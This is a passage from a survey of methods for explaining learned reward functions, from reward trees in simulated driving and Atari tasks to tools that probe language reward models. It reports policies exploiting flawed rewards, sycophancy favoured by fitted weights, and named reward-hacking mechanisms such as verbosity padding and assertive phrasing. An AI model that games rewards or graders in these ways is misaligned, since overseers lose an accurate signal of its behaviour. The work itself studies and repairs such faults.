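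Dividing the score evenly also gives credit to whatever else happened in a good trajectory, as one of the trees shows. Bewley and Lecue collected comparisons from 62 people for RoboCar, a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal. The trained policy sometimes reached the goal and sometimes made no move towards it. The tree correctly gave its highest reward for being within 1.16 units of the goal. Further away, it penalised the car for leaving a narrow horizontal strip and, within the strip, rewarded it for facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, and most successful trajectories in the data had driven straight ahead to a goal on that side. Two episodes late in training were both in the top 10% by learned reward, although in one the car drove straight on with the goal behind it.

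Bewley and Lecue used the tree to diagnose a policy that had already failed. They could have spotted the problem in the same tree earlier, since a reward for facing away from the goal looks wrong even to someone who hasn't seen the policy.

With comparisons computed from the true reward, the trees produced policies about as good as conventional training in two of four tasks and slightly worse ones in the other two. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) compared trees with neural networks in three simulated aircraft tasks. They measured how much performance an agent loses by using the learned reward instead of the true one, as a percentage of the gap between a random policy and one using the true reward. In formation flying, the median loss was 12% for trees and zero for networks. In landing, it was 5% for trees and 1.4% for networks. Trees lost 4% in a task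 that involved chasing another aircraft. These trees used an improved splitting rule that directly reduces the number of wrongly predicted comparisons. Trees using the older rule lost 28% in the formation task.

Bewley and colleagues then read the best tree for the chase, which had 17 leaves. It had learned the important rule of staying above an altitude of 50, but not that the ideal distance to the other aircraft was 20. The lowest distance in any of its rules was 43.3, and it used some features that are not part of the true reward. One leaf gave a good reward for being far away based on a single time step, and the researchers could identify the trajectory that step came from. There is no comparable way to trace a neural network's score back to the training data. The policy trained on this tree still did slightly better than one using the true reward, so the tree's faults did no measurable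 harm in the environment the researchers tested.

### Trees that take images

A tree of thresholds needs meaningful features, but the trees in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023) can also learn from pixels. Each branching point computes a weighted sum of its inputs and turns it into a probability of going left. The reward is the average of all the leaves' values, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf, so the tree can be trained with standard gradient methods on the Bradley-Terry loss. Using only the most probable leaf gives a reward that a person can trace.

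Kalra and Brown's best example is CartPole, where a cart on a track balances a pole. The true reward is 1 per step while the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. The training data came from a random policy, and the pole usually fell long before the cart reached that limit. The learned tree had three branching points. Kalra and Brown plotted each one over the tree's two inputs, pole angle and cart position, and saw that the tree sorted states mostly by angle and had no boundary at the ends of the track.

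A policy trained on this reward scored the full 200 points from the usual starting position. It scored only 7.7 when the cart started at the edge of the permitted range, where a policy trained on the true reward scored 172. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, because good performance in the familiar setting conceals the fault. The explanation did point to a failure in an unseen situation, and the researchers could read the tree before training any policy. The case was easy, though, with only two inputs and a bias the researchers had expected.

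The table compares policies trained on the trees with policies trained on neural-network rewards. For the Atari games, it shows results for the better of two ways to train the tree. The CartPole figures are means, the grid-world figures are percentages of the best possible return, and the Atari figures are averages of the middle half of the results.

| | Tree, most probable leaf | Tree, average of leaves | Neural network |
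|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, usual start | 200.0 | 190.9 | 156.3 |
| CartPole, start at the edge | 7.7 | 8.8 | 20.7 |
| Grid of handwritten digits 0–3 | 95.3 | 98.1 | 99.5 |
| Grid of handwritten digits 0–9 | 92.9 | 97.3 | 97.7 |
| Breakout | 16.6 | 29.3 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider | 64.1 | 94.9 | 254.9 |

The traceable version loses little performance in the simple tasks but a lot in the Atari games. Larger trees are also harder to read. Kalra and Brown could explain the small tree for the digits 0 to 3, but found it hard to say exactly how the deeper tree for the digits 0 to 9 sorted images.

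In the Atari trees, each branching point contains a small image-processing network, so there is no threshold to read. Kalra and Brown instead sorted game frames by their probability of going left and looked at those at the two extremes. In Beam Rider, where the player shoots at enemy ships, the tree gave a high reward just before a hit and a reward of 0 for the yellow flash that marks the hit. The screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life, which probably explains the mistake. Policies trained on this reward moved to one side of the screen and never fired. Policies trained on the neural-network reward did the same, but Kalra and Brown had no way to predict it.

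In Breakout, the tree rewarded missing bricks and showed no sign of detecting when the ball hits one. The difference hardly matters while the player is clearing a wall, but the game puts up a new wall when the old one is gone, so a reward for missing bricks would drop just as the player succeeds. As with heat maps, the reader has to guess from pictures what the frames have in common, and could guess wrong. The tree helps by splitting this guesswork into a few separate questions.

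### Rewards assembled from named criteria

Text doesn't come with features like altitude or distance either, but researchers can create features by having one language model score another's responses on criteria written in plain words. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) builds a reward of this kind from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how its models should behave. A language model turned the constitution into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty, facilitating harmful acts or giving excessively harsh feedback. Each has a definition, a scoring scale and instructions for the grader.

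The reward for a response is a weighted sum of its scores. To find starting weights, Gaebler and colleagues had a language model rank candidate responses according to the constitution, then fitted the weights to those rankings. They used 89 of the criteria, mainly those on which the candidates differed. They repeated this with three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B.

The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet the weight on sycophancy fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive. It was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Anyone who read Gemma's list of weights could see the problem and correct it by changing one number. Gaebler and colleagues tested the correction by asking the models to rate the same text twice, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. Increasing the penalty on sycophancy reduced the difference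 between the two ratings, even for a type of text the researchers had left out of training.

It is harder to say how much accuracy this kind of reward loses. On prompts where helpfulness conflicts with avoiding harm, the criterion-based rewards for Gemma and Qwen agreed with established neural reward models about as often as those models agreed with each other. Agreement was lower for GPT-OSS and in the other tests. The neural models may be wrong where they disagree with the criterion-based rewards, so disagreement doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy. Scores on tests of knowledge and instruction-following stayed broadly stable when the weights changed, though some of the trained models did worse than before training.

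Limiting what a reward can express sometimes helps. Gaebler and colleagues flipped some preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Neural reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the policies. The criterion-based rewards passed on little of it, because their discrimination criterion measures whether a response treats people differently by gender, not which gender benefits.

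### Whether a criterion measures what its name says

A weight labeled "sycophancy" is informative only if the scores track sycophancy. The language model grader may respond to something else, such as a warm tone, and a reader of the weights would not notice. An altitude threshold in a reward tree carries much less of this risk because altitude is a measurement.

A single response often can't show whether a model is being sycophantic, because its agreement with the user may be sincere. The grader designed by Gaebler and colleagues therefore compares the response with new responses to a version of the prompt without the user's opinion, and checks whether the substance changes.

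The training experiments also test whether the criteria measure what their names suggest. If a criterion measured something unrelated to its name, changing its weight should not change the named behaviour. When the researchers shifted weight from liberal to conservative argumentation, a different language model judged the responses more conservative, even on political topics outside the training data. The smaller gap between ratings of liked and disliked texts supports the sycophancy criterion in the same way. But this evidence covers only one kind of sycophancy, because the test and the criterion both measure how an answer changes with the user's stated opinion. OpenAI also used the word for other behaviour in GPT-4o, such as fuelling a user's anger.

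Other results partly support the objection. Even under a heavy penalty, part of the gap between the ratings remained. Gaebler and colleagues attribute this partly to imprecise grading, since a more sycophantic response can get a lower sycophancy score and so be preferred. Raising the weight on helpfulness also made responses more harmful. This was predictable, because the researchers had chosen prompts where being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm, but someone who saw only a large weight on "helpfulness" might not realise that it covers help with harmful requests. The model under training also scored the criteria and ranked the responses itself, so the same blind spot could affect both the scores and the rankings.

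A weight can mislead even if every score is correct. In the car example, only the sum of the weights on humans and dogs affected the fit, because the two always appeared together. Criteria that rise and fall together across the candidate responses have the same problem, so a positive weight on sycophancy might partly reflect some other quality that sycophantic answers tend to share. Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version in which undesirable criteria could not have positive weights. That rules out an explicit bonus for sycophancy, but if the rankings favor sycophancy, they could still raise the weights of related criteria, where a reader would be less likely to look for that preference.

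The experiments also optimised the scores only weakly. Gaebler and colleagues picked the best response from a fixed set of candidates and trained the model to imitate it, so the model could not search for responses that exploit the grader. They leave open what stronger optimisation would do, and cite earlier work in which policies exploited rewards built from such criteria. They also warn that optimisation may shift to behaviour that no criterion covers, and someone reading the weights would learn nothing about that behaviour.

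## Contrasting trajectories and their scores

A person can learn about a reward function without reading it, by comparing how it scores two ways of behaving in the same situation. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, generate such comparisons automatically for learned rewards of any form. Each explanation contains two short trajectories that start in the same state but continue with different actions, and the average reward per step for each. The original is part of a trajectory from a policy trained on the reward, and the counterfactual is an alternative that a program constructs.

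In the paper's illustration, a car that drives straight ahead gets a reward of +4, while a counterfactual in which it swerves towards the other lane gets +2. The +4 alone reveals little about the reward function. Comparing the two scores suggests that it penalises either swerving or getting close to the other lane, but telling which would require another comparison, such as with a swerve to the other side.

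### Why trajectories instead of single states

Some of the inputs that Michaud and colleagues built by hand could never occur in the game. A counterfactual trajectory comes from the simulator, so some sequence of actions always leads to it. Wehner and colleagues also chose trajectories because comparing single states can miss plans that take several steps. *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions*, Wehner's 2023 thesis behind the paper, describes an early attempt with single states, in which a program added or removed objects at random and showed the change with the largest effect. Wehner found the results useful but not varied enough.

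A short trajectory can still mislead if the learned reward includes potential shaping. In the shaped corridor from the previous section, contrasting reaching the goal (−4) with waiting in state 2 (−0.5 per step) would suggest that the reward favours waiting. Longer trajectories would not correct this impression, because the reader sees the average reward per step, which stays at −0.5 however long the agent waits.

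### Six criteria and one score

A program can construct a huge number of counterfactuals, so it needs a way to choose between them. Wehner and colleagues adapted six criteria from research on explanations and psychology:

| Criterion | What it favours | How the program measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in reward | Absolute difference between the two average rewards |
| Proximity | Similar trajectories | Distance from each step to its closest match in the other trajectory |
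| Diversity | Pairs unlike those already shown | Differences in length and starting time, and whether the counterfactual scores higher or lower |
| State importance | Starting where the choice of action matters | Entropy of the policy's action probabilities |
| Realisticness | Behaviour that a policy trained on the reward would be likely to show | Average reward of the counterfactual minus that of the original |
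| Sparsity | Little for the reader to compare | Total number of steps, the fewer the better |

The program rescales each criterion to run from 0 to 1, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. Wehner and colleagues propose choosing the weights in a calibration phase, by trying random sets and keeping the one whose explanations help a particular reader learn the most.

The formula for state importance doesn't match its description. Wehner and colleagues want to start from states where the policy strongly prefers some actions, and say they maximise negative entropy. But the formula they print, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), is ordinary entropy, which is highest when the policy has no preference. A policy that picks one of four actions with probability 0.97 and the others with 0.01 each has an entropy of 0.17, while one that picks all four equally often has 1.39. If the program maximises the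 printed formula, it selects the opposite kind of state from the one they intended.

### How the program finds a counterfactual

The main generator adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs that estimates the value of a move by trying out random continuations. Here the value is the combined score of the explanation:

1. The program takes one state of the original trajectory as the starting point. Each node in its search tree is a partial trajectory from there, and each branch is an action or the decision to stop.
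2. It selects a node with untried branches, balancing branches that have scored well against branches it has seldom visited.
3. It tries a new branch from that node.
4. It continues with random actions, with a 35% chance of stopping at each step. Then it cuts the original to the same length and scores the pair.
5. It uses the score to update the estimated value of every action that led there.
6. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 5, it commits to the action with the highest estimate and searches again from the resulting state, until the counterfactual ends.
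7. It repeats all this from every state in the original trajectory and keeps the pair with the highest score.

To save time, the program ignores actions that the policy would choose with a probability of 0.003 or less.

A simpler generator, called deviate and continue, also starts from every state. It samples actions from the policy until one leads to a different state than the original trajectory reached, and makes three such deviations in a row. It then follows the policy, with a 55% chance of stopping at each step, and again keeps the best pair. A third generator, used as a baseline, picks a random starting point and random actions. All three need to reset the environment to an earlier state, which not every environment allows.

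### A neural network as the reader

Wehner and colleagues tested the explanations on one learned reward in one gridworld, a burning building of 6 by 6 squares with seven people to rescue, some obstacles and a fire extinguisher in one corner. The true reward is 10 for each person saved and 1 for each step spent using the extinguisher. They trained a policy on this reward and collected 1,000 demonstrations from it. They then applied adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to the demonstrations, which produced the learned reward and a second policy. Each generator made one explanation for each of 1,000 trajectories from the second policy.

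The researchers used neural networks in place of human readers. For each generator, they trained networks on 800 explanations to predict the average reward of each trajectory and the difference between the two averages. The networks received 46 hand-made features of each trajectory rather than the grid itself. These features included the number of people saved, the average distance to the extinguisher and the number of steps next to a wall. The researchers then measured how closely the predictions correlated with the learned reward on 600 new explanations, 200 from each generator. The table gives the correlations reported in the thesis.

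| | Tree search | Deviate and continue | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality score | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Seconds per explanation | 14.86 | 5.46 | 0.04 |
| Average length in steps | 2.76 | 4.96 | 7.41 |
| Correlation, single trajectories | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Correlation, differences | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

The quality scores are averaged over random weights between 0 and 1 on the six criteria, so an explanation that was perfect on all six would score about 3. Tree search did best, largely because its explanations scored much higher on realisticness. But they averaged fewer than three steps, which leaves little room for the multi-step plans that were one reason to use trajectories.

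At the best correlation, 0.60, the predictions account for only about 36% of the variation in the rewards. Wehner and colleagues suggest that the network may have had too few examples, that the features may have left out something important, or that the explanations covered too few situations. They also describe the learned reward as noisy, often giving different scores to situations that look alike.

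The experiment doesn't show that the contrast itself helps. Wehner varied the importance of predicting differences from one eighth to about forty times that of predicting single rewards, with no clear effect on either task. The contrast may have added nothing for the network, since the difference follows from the two single rewards by subtraction, though Wehner takes the result as a sign that the two tasks support each other. A fairer test would compare the pairs with twice as many unpaired trajectories, and Wehner proposes this comparison for a study with people.

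### What the network can show about a human reader

The simulated tester in REVEALE could compute correct judgements from the true reward. Wehner and colleagues' network had no access to the true reward, so its success shows that the explanations contain usable information about the learned reward, but not that people could extract it. Nobody would study 800 explanations, as Wehner acknowledges, though people may need far fewer than a network does.

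Predicting a reward is also a different task from finding a fault in it. The network has no information about what the designers wanted, so it could predict a misaligned reward perfectly without detecting the misalignment. A person might notice an absurd score even if they predicted the same reward poorly. Wehner reports that the researchers and a few informal test subjects did notice faults. In some situations, the learned reward gave no positive value to using the extinguisher. It also often gave higher scores for standing on a person, even when this had no apparent benefit, although the agent has to stand next to people to rescue them. These observations are anecdotal, but they are more relevant to the method's purpose than the correlations are.

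The choice of stand-in also affects which generator looks best. When Wehner and colleagues replaced the network with a linear model, explanations from deviate and continue were more informative than those from tree search.

The criterion that mattered most differed between the two models trained on the explanations. Wehner and colleagues generated explanations with 30 random sets of weights on the criteria and checked which weights went with better predictions. For the network, validity mattered most, perhaps because large differences in reward are easier to learn from. Realisticness, proximity, diversity and state importance helped moderately, while sparsity made almost no difference or did slight harm. The best single set for the network still had a weight of 0.851 on sparsity, which the researchers think may be a fluke of trying only 30 sets. For the linear model trained on tree-search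 explanations, realisticness mattered most.

People would probably benefit more from sparsity than a network would, because they can follow only a few differences at once, while a network can process all 46 features together. Research on other kinds of counterfactuals also suggests that standard criteria are an imperfect guide to what people want. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study in which 20 crowd-workers preferred the counterfactual favoured by proximity in only 63.81% of cases. Those counterfactuals explained classifiers' predictions, so the figure may not carry over to rewards. Only 21% of 100 studies on counterfactual methods included any evaluation with users, according to a survey cited in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024).

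### What "out of distribution" means here

Wehner and colleagues conclude that the network generalises to out-of-distribution examples, by which they mean trajectories made by a different generator. These differ from the training trajectories in length, starting time and how sensibly the agent acts, but they come from the same kind of building, with the same objects and learned reward. A third of the test explanations came from the generator that also supplied the training data, so the correlation on the rest was probably below 0.60.

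Wehner reports that the correlation was at least 0.95 on new explanations from the same generator. It fell to 0.60 or less on the mixed set, although that set contained no new kind of situation. This casts doubt on whether a reader trained on such explanations could predict the reward in a novel scenario. For example, if a building contained an object that the training data lacked, none of the 46 features would describe it.

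Restricting counterfactuals to what the agent can bring about makes this worse. Michaud and colleagues exposed the reward for a missing goal by adding and removing goals, changes that no sequence of actions in the original world could have made. If dogs always accompany people in the simulator, no choice of steering and braking will produce a lone dog. The method could show one only if a tester who had already thought of that case added it to the environment.

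An explanation of familiar behaviour can still help a reader make predictions about an unfamiliar scene. A reader who learned that the learned reward function assigns no value to the extinguisher could expect it to fail in a building with nobody left to rescue, where the extinguisher is the only source of true reward. Wehner and colleagues did not test such predictions.

### Which faults the criteria favour or hide

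Realisticness raises the score of a counterfactual that the learned reward function rates above the original. For instance, suppose the difference in average reward can range from −1 to +1. With the weights that worked best for the network (0.982 for validity and 0.303 for realisticness), a counterfactual that beats the original by 0.5 gets 0.72 from these two criteria, and one that falls short by 0.5 gets 0.57. The second would have to fall short by about 0.68 to score as high as the first. Diversity favours a mix of counterfactuals with higher and lower rewards than the original, but Wehner and colleagues found that it had little influence on which explanations the program chose.

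This bias helps find bad behaviour that the reward overvalues, such as standing on a person. Further training would encourage such behaviour. If a car's reward gave ten points for running over a lone dog, and the simulator contained such a dog, both validity and realisticness would favour showing the car running it over.

A reward function that wrongly ignores something is harder to catch. Reward A, for example, gives stopping and driving on the same score when a dog is alone in the road. The program looks for large differences in reward, so validity, the most important criterion for the network, counts against the one pair that would reveal the fault.

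The policy narrows the selection further, because it supplies the original trajectories and both main generators use it to decide which actions to consider. Wehner warns that this biases the explanations towards the policy's behaviour. Explanations that stay near the policy's usual routes could make a reward look better than it is, since the earlier maze experiment suggests that rewards from the same learning method may be sensible only near those routes. Wehner also points out that developers must train a policy before they can explain the reward, so they can't use the explanations to inspect the reward before training. This matters less if they can train the policy safely in a simulator.

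### Work since 2024

There seems to be no study of these explanations with human readers, and no test on a second learned reward. Most related work explains policies. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six works that compare an agent's sequence of actions with a counterfactual one. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) uses such comparisons to show that departing from an agent's chosen path leads to worse results in two simulated control tasks. This method takes the reward as given, so a misaligned reward would make bad behaviour look justified. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for alternative actions that would have led to a better outcome, which also assumes a trusted measure of what is better.

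Scale remains a limitation. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactuals in reinforcement learning only in simplified environments such as gridworlds and Atari games. Wehner proposed extending the method to language models by contrasting sentences, and *RewardExplainer* now tests its explanations on rewritten responses.

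*CRED* (2026) uses more than one environment, but to learn a reward rather than explain one. It chooses which trajectories people should compare by combining counterfactual reasoning with changes to the environment. In a study with 25 participants, the rewards learned for a tabletop robot task had a median correlation of 0.97 with the intended reward, against 0.75 and 0.51 for two alternative methods. The participants followed instructions that defined the intended reward, so the study does not show whether they could have discovered an unknown fault.

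## Explaining the reward models that train language models

To turn a prompt and a response into one number, a language model's reward model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers that every layer of the network updates. At the end, it combines the last token's list, h, with a fixed list of weights, w:

r = w · h + b,

where w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and b is a constant. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, studies two reward models in which h has 4,096 entries.

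None of those entries has a name, unlike the 46 features that described a trajectory in the burning building. A tester cannot work through the possible inputs either, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹ responses of ten tokens. The properties that people care about, such as accuracy or politeness, don't vary one at a time, because a politer answer uses different words and is often longer. (Gaebler and colleagues avoid the problem by building the reward from named criteria, but most reward models have no such list.)

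A single score means little by itself because scales differ between reward models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten reward models the same question and the same set of answers. The average score was −30.4 for one model and 16.6 for another. Explanations therefore compare scores from the same model, often for two versions of one response.

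### Rewriting a response one attribute at a time

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) explains why a reward model scored one response above another by rewriting both. GPT-4o makes 15 versions of each response, each targeting a different attribute, such as correctness, harmlessness, verbosity or assertiveness. It first identifies the words relevant to the attribute, then edits the response based on them to make the winning response worse or the losing one better. The reward model then scores each version against the other original response. If the order flips, the version is a counterfactual, which suggests that the attribute mattered. If the order stays the same, the version is a semifactual, which shows, for example, that the winning response would still have won if it had been vaguer.

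Jiang and colleagues tried this on three small reward models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters. On two datasets of short responses, they could flip the order of 69% and 80% of the pairs by editing either response. On a dataset with responses of about 800 words, they could do so for 33%. Two less directed ways of rewriting never flipped more than 26% of the pairs.

The share of pairs that an attribute flips roughly measures how sensitive the reward model is to that attribute. Only one of the three models had been trained on harmlessness comparisons. On such comparisons, its preferences flipped especially often when the winning response became more harmful, so the method recovered a difference the researchers already knew about. But flips also depend on how close the original scores were. If two responses score 2.0 and 1.9, almost any edit can reverse their ranking.

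In one example, a user asks about betting on dog fights, and the model trained on harmlessness data correctly scored an evasive answer above a helpful one. But the evasive answer's score rose when GPT-4o made it disrespectful to the user, and also when GPT-4o added false information. Adding detailed advice on picking winning dogs raised the helpful answer's score, in one version above the evasive answer's. Two reward models with 8 billion parameters also scored disrespectful versions higher.

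In another example, two of the models scored an answer higher for not looking up the owner of a phone number. One model's preference flipped when that answer became less polite, less assertive or less relevant. The other's flipped only when the answer became less informative or less careful with sensitive information. An accuracy test would have marked both models correct on this pair, so it could not have distinguished them, just as it could not distinguish the car's rewards A and C.

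These faults appeared on fairly ordinary inputs, because the pairs came from public preference datasets and the rewrites stayed close to the originals. The method also cannot find a bias that none of the 15 attributes describes.

### Training an explainer on the reward model's scores

*RewardExplainer*, from September 2026, removes the fixed list. It trains a language model to say in its own words what raised a response's score, and uses the reward model to check each explanation:

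1. GPT-4o reads a prompt and two scored responses and describes what the higher-scoring response does more of. A smaller model, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, learns to imitate these descriptions.
2. The smaller model, the explainer, writes several candidate explanations for each new pair. Each one names a single behaviour that an editor could add or remove.
3. GPT-5.4-mini adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, leaving everything else alone as far as possible.
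4. The reward model scores both edited responses. If the explanation is right, the first score should rise and the second should fall.
5. Explanations that pass both checks become good examples, and an equal number of the others become bad ones. The explainer then trains on the contrast with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes the good text more probable relative to the bad without a separate reward model.

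After training, the explainer can describe a new pair of responses without any edits. One example involves the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is −1. The higher-scoring response works through several steps and arrives at 24, while the lower-scoring one gives the answer 4 and a confidence of 95%. According to the explainer, the first response scored higher because it provides a step-by-step explanation. Removing the steps lowered the first response's score by 3.6 points, and adding steps to the other response raised its score by 1.3. Since both answers are wrong, the reward model seems to have rewarded the form of a solution.

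The researchers tested the explainer on 300 new pairs, with three explanations for each. The table shows the percentage of explanations from a 4-billion-parameter explainer that passed both checks. For the first column, GPT-4o chose three attributes from Jiang and colleagues' list.

| Reward model | Attributes from a list | GPT-4o's own explanations | Explainer before DPO | Explainer after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
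| FsfairX | 21.1 | 35.6 | 32.3 | 48.4 |
| Skywork (1.7 billion parameters) | 23.1 | 35.0 | 27.1 | 41.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2 | 38.1 | 38.0 | 42.9 |

Feedback from the reward model clearly helped, but more than half of the explanations still failed at least one check, and it is hard to say how good a 48% pass rate is. Score changes in random directions would pass both checks 25% of the time. The attributes did worse than that, so passing probably requires more than a change in the right direction. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Jiang and colleagues, because their method would have tried all 15 attributes on the pair itself.

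The checks depend on edits that change only the intended behaviour, which is difficult to do in text. In one example, GPT-5-mini was meant to make a response answer the question "Why can cattle fly?" directly. The original response included a garbled claim that cattle have wings. GPT-5-mini added a plain statement at the start that cattle cannot fly, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. This made the response more direct but also gave it a correct answer, and the reward model may have responded to that. On average, GPT-5-mini rated such additions 9.6 out of 10 for changing only what they should. It was rating its own edits, but a second language model gave them 9.5.

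### Six suspect mechanisms and an attempt to remove them

The researchers looked for biases by running the explainer on 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. They kept the explanations that survived the edits, grouped them with GPT-5.5's help, and picked out six mechanisms that could raise a score without improving the answer. They illustrated all six with a question about how accurate an updated model will be, to which the plain answer is around 70%.

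| Mechanism | What it does to the plain answer |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | States the 70% a second time in other words |
| Polished prestige style | Replaces "expect" with "anticipate" and "around" with "approximately" |
| Contextual mirroring | Repeats the earlier accuracy of 68% from the question |
| Scope broadening | Mentions precision and recall, which the user did not ask about |
| Assertive decisiveness | Changes "can expect" to "should expect" |
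| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Adds a confidence of roughly 80–90% |

These are more specific than "verbosity" or "assertiveness", so a developer can write training examples that target them. Someone still has to decide which ones are faults. A confidence range improves an answer if the range is right, but the reward model can't be used to determine whether it is. The explainer had also already been trained on two collections assembled to cover known ways of exploiting reward models.

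To repair the reward model, the researchers had GPT-4o insert a suspect mechanism into the worse response of a human-labelled pair, and they kept the pair if the other response was still better. They then trained the reward model on these pairs and, as a control, trained a second copy on the same number of ordinary pairs. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench measure resistance to superficial cues, and JudgeBench measures general ability.

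| | FsfairX | RM-Mistral-7B | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardHackBench, original | 70.2 | 70.2 | 76.9 |
| RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs | 74.8 | 76.2 | 77.6 |
| RewardHackBench, targeted pairs | 77.8 | 78.7 | 78.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench, original | 62.6 | 69.0 | 75.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench, ordinary pairs | 65.1 | 70.1 | 76.4 |
| JudgeBiasBench, targeted pairs | 70.4 | 74.5 | 76.6 |
| JudgeBench, original | 58.6 | 63.5 | 70.7 |
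| JudgeBench, ordinary pairs | 59.4 | 61.6 | 71.5 |
| JudgeBench, targeted pairs | 60.3 | 62.2 | 70.3 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary extra data accounted for about 60% to 70% of the improvement. The explanations made a larger difference on JudgeBiasBench for the first two models, but for Skywork they added at most 0.4 points over ordinary data on either benchmark.

Most of the six mechanisms concern style, yet in RewardHackBench's style category, training on the targeted pairs helped no more than training on ordinary ones for any of the three models. The targeted pairs' advantage came largely from other categories, such as broken reasoning for the first two models. The targeted training therefore helped, but possibly not by removing the biases the explainer had named.

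### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Christian and colleagues limited responses to a single token so that they could test every possible response instead of choosing what to vary. They asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer. Models built on Llama 3 scored about 128,000 answers and those built on Gemma scored about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and bits of computer code. Nine of the ten models ranked in the top twenty on the original RewardBench leaderboard, and the tenth was the best model of its size.

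Two reward models from the same developer gave very different rankings. One ranked "LOVE" first, and the other ranked "freedom" first. The first model's lowest-ranked items were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the second's were mostly fragments of code. Both gave very low scores to words for groups of people. The second model scored "homosexuals" at −11.31, below "jihadists" at −11.06, and the first scored "blacks" at −9.25, close to "killers" at −9.31.

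Christian and colleagues suggest that the words for these groups appear disproportionately often in the unsafe or rejected responses of the training data. If so, the words are spurious features, like the colour of the cubes in Hwang and colleagues' experiments. The explanation is plausible, but the rankings alone are not enough to confirm it, and Christian and colleagues did not change the training data to see whether the scores would recover.

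The researchers also found that common words tended to score higher in all ten models when the question asked for the best thing ever. But common words are often positive, and after the researchers controlled for sentiment, the effect remained significant in only two models. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the same control raised the number of models with a significant effect from seven to eight. A general preference for common words is therefore less certain than the first result suggests.

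This method tests reward models on inputs unlike their training data, since few preference datasets are likely to contain a code fragment as the answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. It also doesn't require anyone to suspect a bias in advance. The results need careful interpretation because most of these tokens have no correct score. The low scores for groups of people stand out because they are so close to the scores for violent words. The score for a one-word answer may also be a poor guide to the score for a paragraph that mentions the same group. However, Christian and colleagues used an optimisation method to search for longer sequences with extreme scores, and report similar biases in them.

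### Searching for responses with the wrong score

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search longer responses by letting the reward model guide the writing. To find a good response with a low score, they start with a policy trained to give good responses. At each step the policy proposes its most probable next tokens, and the program chooses the token that minimises

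r(text so far + token) − α log π(token),

where π(token) is the probability that the policy gives the token and α sets how much fluency counts. The result should still be a good response, because a good policy proposed every word, but it should score as badly as possible. (The paper prints a plus sign before α, which would favour improbable words if α is positive. The minus sign matches what Pathmanathan and Huang describe.) To find bad responses with high scores, they train a second policy on flipped preference labels and choose the tokens that raise the score.

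A response counts as a failure if it is good or bad as intended but the reward model ranks it wrongly against the other response in the original pair. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 judged whether responses met the first condition. For good responses, the search found failures more effectively than random rewriting or Jiang and colleagues' attributes. For bad responses, the older methods also worked reasonably well.

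Pathmanathan and Huang then used the failures to repair the reward model. They selected the 5% of training pairs that the model ranked most confidently. For each pair, they generated one good response and one bad response that the model scored wrongly. This added two new pairs for each one selected, which enlarged the dataset by 10%, and they retrained the model on the result. On 512 unaltered test pairs from each of two datasets, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% (three pairs) and from 68.8% to 67.0% (nine pairs).

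The robustness test used changes that the search had not produced. Another language model padded the test responses, repeated harmful phrases, put harmful words in capitals or misspelled them. These changes made the original reward models rank more pairs wrongly, so their scores depended partly on spelling and length. The repaired models lost less accuracy on average, although they did slightly worse with capitals. They were also more robust than models trained with an older method that makes the dataset eight times as large.

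This is better evidence about unfamiliar inputs than a test on more responses from the same search. It is an incomplete explanation, however, because the search finds wrongly scored texts but not what they have in common. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge this and suggest analysing the collected examples by attribute. The explainer described above could help with this.

### Following the score back through the network

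The methods so far need only scores, but with an open model, researchers can also examine how the network computes them. Each layer adds to the internal state in two steps. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, then an MLP block processes each token separately. The final state h is the sum of the starting state and all these additions. Since the score is a weighted sum of the entries of h, it splits into a share for each block. If a block adds (2, 1) to h and the weights are (3, −4), its share of the score is 6 − 4 = 2.

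Nadaf's software library computes these shares for any open reward model of the usual design. Nadaf tested it on two 32-layer models, using about 695 preference pairs per model. One, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, has a single list of weights. The other, ArmoRM, scores 19 objectives and combines them in proportions that depend on the prompt, so Nadaf used the average of its 19 weight lists.

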